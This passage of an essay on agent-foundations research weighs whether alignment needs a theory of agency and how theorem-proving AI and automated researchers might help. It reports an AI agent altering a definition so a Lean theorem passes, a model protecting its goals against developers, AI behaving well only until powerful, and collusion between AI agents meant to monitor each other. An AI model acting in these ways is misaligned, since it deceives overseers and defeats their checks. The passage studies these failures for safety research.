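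An experiment in the style of Kenton and colleagues could help separate these explanations. Evaluators could tell some copies of the model that the developers now want something different, and tell others that nothing they do in training will affect later models. A model that defers to its developers should change its behaviour in the first case. A model that is protecting any goal should stop trying to protect it in the second. If the model writes the same thoughts in both cases, imitation becomes more likely. Evaluators could run this experiment without a general theory of agency, but they would need a definition of goal-directed behaviour precise enough to determine which conditions to vary.

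### What each side would have to see

Dewey said in 2017 that the thing most likely to change his mind would be someone using a complete axiomatic description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a current AI system. Kenton and colleagues came fairly close when they used their definition of an agent to find a flaw in a proposed safeguard for content recommenders, though they analysed a proposal rather than a deployed product, and their definition covers much less than Dewey had in mind. Wyeth would need to see more, because his doubts are about unity. A single set of principles would have to deal with problems researchers now treat separately, such as incomplete preferences, logical uncertainty and trust in a successor, and ideally predict something unexpected about trained networks.

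It is harder to say what evidence should make believers in a clean theory of agency less confident. One bad sign would be partial theories accumulating for years without anyone unifying them. Another would be finding that networks trained on different tasks plan by unrelated mechanisms. Ngo could regard both as the kind of disorder that precedes a new paradigm, so believers who want their view to be testable would have to say in advance how long that disorder may last.

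The most useful evidence on whether alignment must wait for a theory of agency is how well developers can predict what new models will do. If developers repeatedly and correctly forecast how new models will behave in situations unlike those they were tested in, including models that could do serious damage, people who think alignment must wait should become less sure. A future review by METR might then find that risk is low because of how a company trained its models. People who think alignment needn't wait should become less sure if those forecasts keep failing and more data doesn't improve them, or if a laboratory has a plainly misaligned model and no idea how to repair it, as Soares described.

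Dewey also expected that if people lacked some vital piece of understanding, at least some of the resulting failures would show up early, in systems too weak to cause a disaster. He made an exception for an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to. Developers can partly check his expectation by comparing each new model's worst faults with those already found in its predecessors. If the faults are mostly familiar and becoming rarer, testing is working. If each generation has serious faults of a kind that nobody had thought to test for, the tests on the last generation were a poor guide to this one, and Soares's case for understanding the system first becomes much stronger.

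## Can theorem-proving AI settle these questions?

In 2026, an academic mathematician wrote in the online discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* that amateurs were getting language models to prove career-defining theorems. Another participant thought the big breakthroughs so far had come from strong professionals asking models to prove important results. According to Levine, mathematics done with AI often comes with a proof that a computer can check. The best-known proof checker is Lean, a language for writing proofs in such detail that a small program can verify every step, so readers don't have to trust the author, human or machine.

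A theory of agency needs more than proofs. Somebody also has to find the right statement to prove and judge whether its definitions capture the informal concept. Wentworth's example of a device that leaks secrets by radio illustrates this. It is easy to prove that an eavesdropper learns nothing about the secrets from a signal that has zero mutual information with them, but it was harder to think of using mutual information instead of correlation. And engineers could check every line of the proof without noticing that the device also gives off vibrations.

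### An old theorem in checkable form

AI has made the most progress in proving statements that people have already formulated. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how Resolution, an AI safety startup, used agents to formalise Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities. A singularity is a point where a curve or surface crosses itself or comes to a sharp tip. Roughly, Hironaka proved that a shape that has singularities can be replaced by a smooth one that matches it everywhere else.

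The theorem matters to Resolution because of *singular learning theory*, the study of which solution a learner will settle on when many are equally good. The game agent that learned to go right instead of seeking the coin shows why this is a safety question. According to the theory, a learner that follows Bayes's rule comes to favour solutions surrounded by many others that are nearly as good. Levine illustrates this with simple loss functions of two weights, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is *a*² + *b*², about 0.008% of settings have a loss of at most 0.0001. If the loss is *a*²*b*², every setting where either weight is 0 has zero loss, and about 5.6% of settings fall within the same limit, some 700 times as many. For more complicated losses, mathematicians work out how fast this share shrinks as the limit is lowered by resolving the singularities.

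A Resolution researcher wrote two plans with the help of agents. One was a summary for people, and the other was 112 pages of small steps that closely followed the existing literature. An agent then carried out the longer plan by directing other agents, which did pen-and-paper mathematics, wrote Lean and checked that the work was on track. The project took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. Lean's main library, which experts built over years, has about 2.1 million lines.

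Resolution says it has already used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory, and hopes eventually to shape how models learn. But developers train networks by gradient descent, not Bayes's rule, and Levine lists the link between the two as an open problem. The formalised theorem makes the theory easier to build on, but doesn't show that the theory describes real networks.

### Programs that read each other's code

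*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) addresses a topic within agent foundations itself. It studies programs that read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma, as FairBot does, but that can search only for proofs of up to *k* symbols. The version of FairBot with this limit is called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) listed the result of a match between the two as an open problem.

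The solution uses a symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code gives CupodBot's code. Duclaux and colleagues designed their proof system so that the same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches must therefore both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have a proof that CupodBot cooperates, yet CupodBot would defect, which is impossible in a system that proves only true statements. So both searches fail, and by default DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever *k* is.

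The researchers designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code, which came to about 159,000 lines in two months. It contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas, but a reader has to trust only ten definitions and an existing logic library. That is a good division of labour, since people can study ten definitions closely.

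The project also refuted a published claim about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, you will defect". Critch and his co-authors had said that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but it defects against every opponent once *k* is large enough. If there were a short enough proof that DIMCID defects, there would also be a proof of "if I cooperate, you will defect", because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. DIMCID would then defect. By Löb's theorem, this means that a proof that DIMCID defects exists. The argument applies to any opponent. Emmy took $5 instead of $10 for much the same reason, although DIMCID's flawed rule seems fair because it appears to punish only opponents who would exploit it.

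Some matches remain undecided. Duclaux and colleagues define a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. It finds no such proof against DupocBot, so it cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would have to prove, in at most *k* symbols, that the program's search through all proofs of up to *k* symbols fails. Whether such a proof exists depends on an open question about how many symbols a system needs to show that it has no short contradictions. Lean can check an answer, but neither people nor models have found one.

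A proof that programs will cooperate doesn't show that their cooperation is good. Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation to model collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other. They also simulated populations of eight programs that had only partial information about their opponents. In one setting, programs cooperated only if they assigned at least an 80% probability to facing an opponent with which they would cooperate. When a signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about who the opponent was, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. This would give an overseer who wanted to prevent collusion a reason to limit what agents can learn about each other, but trading partners might want them to learn more.

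### How long must the proof be?

Levine's first open problem is an example of a question that is ready for a theorem prover. When a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", Löb's theorem guarantees a proof of P but doesn't give its length. Suppose the system proves the "if" statement in *k* symbols, and P is |P| symbols long. The problem is to find the smallest function F such that P always has a proof of at most F(*k*, |P|) symbols.

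Critch's bounded form of Löb's theorem, an early version of which is in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), covers programs that search for proofs only up to a length limit. Let P(*k*) be the statement "two copies of FairBot with limit *k* cooperate". If P(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* symbols, both programs find it and cooperate, so P(*k*) is true. Suppose the proof system can prove this for every *k* above some number. The bounded theorem then implies that P(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* symbols for every *k* above some threshold. Two copies of FairBot with the same large enough limit therefore cooperate.

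Nobody has calculated that threshold. Duclaux and colleagues proved the bounded theorem for their system, but parts of their argument for cooperation show that a proof exists without showing how long it is. Another part requires the system to verify its own proofs, and their only bound on the length of that verification is a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough for the theorem, because they apply the bound only to proofs whose length grows like a power of the logarithm of *k*, and any power of the logarithm is smaller than *k* once *k* is large enough. But *k* may have to be very large. If the verification took exactly (log₂ *k*)¹⁶ symbols, for example, it would fit within the limit only once *k* exceeded about 3 × 10³².

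Levine asks for an explicit threshold in one specific system. As a first step, he suggests writing a proof search for two particular agents in a weak system and recording the smallest proof-length limit at which they cooperate. Even a low threshold might be impractical, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Duclaux and colleagues prove what their programs would do because running them would take too long. Still, a low threshold would mean that real agents might be able to cooperate this way, whereas a threshold of 10³² symbols would make the result only of theoretical interest.

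AI has already improved this part of the theory. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems for Levine in one night. Levine then asked OpenAI's Sol to check whether they were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. While checking the problem about Löb's theorem, Sol found a gap in the proof that Critch published in a journal in 2019, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected one of the theorem's assumptions later that month.

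### Finding the right statement

Sol's discovery led to a better statement, and Fable's 200 pages show that models can produce new questions in bulk. But most of the problems in Levine's survey use terms that are already defined. Critch's own list from ten years earlier, *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016), is for people "with a taste for theory-building". Its first problem is to define "logical control", and its second is to find a theory of bounded rationality that one can prove things about. A prover can't start on either until someone proposes a definition.

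The exception in Levine's survey is the problem of networks that learn in sudden stages. In some simple networks, gradient descent pauses for long periods at points where the loss can still fall, but only in certain directions. Singular learning theory measures a solution by taking the share of nearby parameter settings whose loss is almost as low, and finding how fast that share shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. At these pauses, the share doesn't shrink to zero, because some nearby settings have lower loss. Levine suggests counting only the settings whose loss is close to the current one, whether above or below. An AI model could quickly calculate what follows from this proposal, but someone would still have to decide whether the result explains anything about learning.

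Automation can also change a statement that people already had. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that long formalisation projects fail partly because "statements drift" as agents work on them. In a Manifund grant proposal, *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a mathematician reports having seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. Lean would still accept the proof, because it is a valid proof of the altered theorem. For example, if the formal definition of a certain kind of agent accidentally contradicts itself, no agent satisfies it, so the theorem that every such agent accepts shutdown is vacuously true.

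The mathematician proposed that people write the definitions and statements without AI, and add small lemmas to test them. In the shutdown example, a useful lemma would be that at least one agent satisfies the definition. AI would write most of the proofs, and a separate tool would check that it had proved the original statements. This is slower than leaving everything to AI, but statements are usually much shorter than proofs. The mathematician also concedes that alignment theory currently lacks good conjectures and definitions more than it lacks proofs, and that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system.

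People who work on such definitions have had mixed results with language models. David Lorell, Wentworth's co-author on natural latents, tries to give a model a task at least once a day. Until mid-2026, he and Wentworth found models most useful for finding known facts. The models could also write good code for simple experiments and occasionally complete a dense but conceptually simple proof. They were almost always useless for anything new, because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. The pair found the newer models Fable and Sol better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but hadn't yet decided whether they could contribute new theory.

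Other researchers disagree about how much theoretical work anyone can delegate. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, where Levine announced his collection of problems, one commenter said that many problems in agent foundations are either ill-defined or too hard. The commenter's example of an ill-defined problem was working out what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, for which philosophers would first have to list the properties of a good answer. Benson-Tilsen doubted that anyone can even direct newcomers to the parts of alignment that matter. Another participant found Fable close to superhuman with the right tools, lacking only a "spark of genius", but a new definition requires much of what Fable would then lack.

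### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, might seem to show that AI can already do alignment research without this help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small language models, including deception, flattery and making up facts. For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 43%, and a method that left any benchmark unimproved would score zero.

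The best methods reduced all ten faults, and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning method was the best of roughly 150. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

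This was a search for methods that raise a given score, which is more like proving a stated theorem than finding a definition. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because benchmarks for them already existed, and they contrast them with tasks where human judgement is too unreliable to catch a researcher's mistakes. They count a model as deceptive if, under pressure, it states something it privately knows to be false, so a model that misled people using only true statements would not count. They also found that when agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, as Goodhart's law suggests. Using several benchmarks helped, but people had to choose them.

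### Would cheap proofs lead to better definitions?

Fast automated proofs might help with definitions indirectly. People are often better at judging particular cases than general rules. Without a theory of optimisation or manipulation, they can see that a bottle cap shouldn't score higher as an optimiser than someone solving a Rubik's cube, and that an investment fund shouldn't set off an alarm so that its owners will shut it down. Thinking of such cases was the slow part. A researcher could now give a prover a proposed definition of a corrigible agent and check whether any agent that satisfies it would interfere with its shutdown button. If this took only hours, researchers could try hundreds of definitions and discard most of them. This could expose problems like the one in DIMCID, whose rule sounded reasonable until someone worked out what it implied.

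The opposing view is that theorem-proving AI speeds up everything except the missing judgement about whether a definition fits real systems. *Agent foundations* points out that mathematics can be valid without describing anything real. Even a million failed attempts to refute a definition test it only against objections that its formal model can express. If the model contained only radio signals, for example, a prover would never find the vibrations. Researchers might also drift towards questions that provers can answer, and many quick results could make the field look healthier than it is.

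Each argument is right about some of the concepts. Shutdown, cooperation between programs and rational choice all have formal models in which a bad definition produces visibly bad behaviour, so automated proofs should help there soon. For harm and manipulation, a person has to label each case, and people disagree about the labels. A prover could quickly generate many borderline examples of manipulation, but researchers would still have to decide which ones count.
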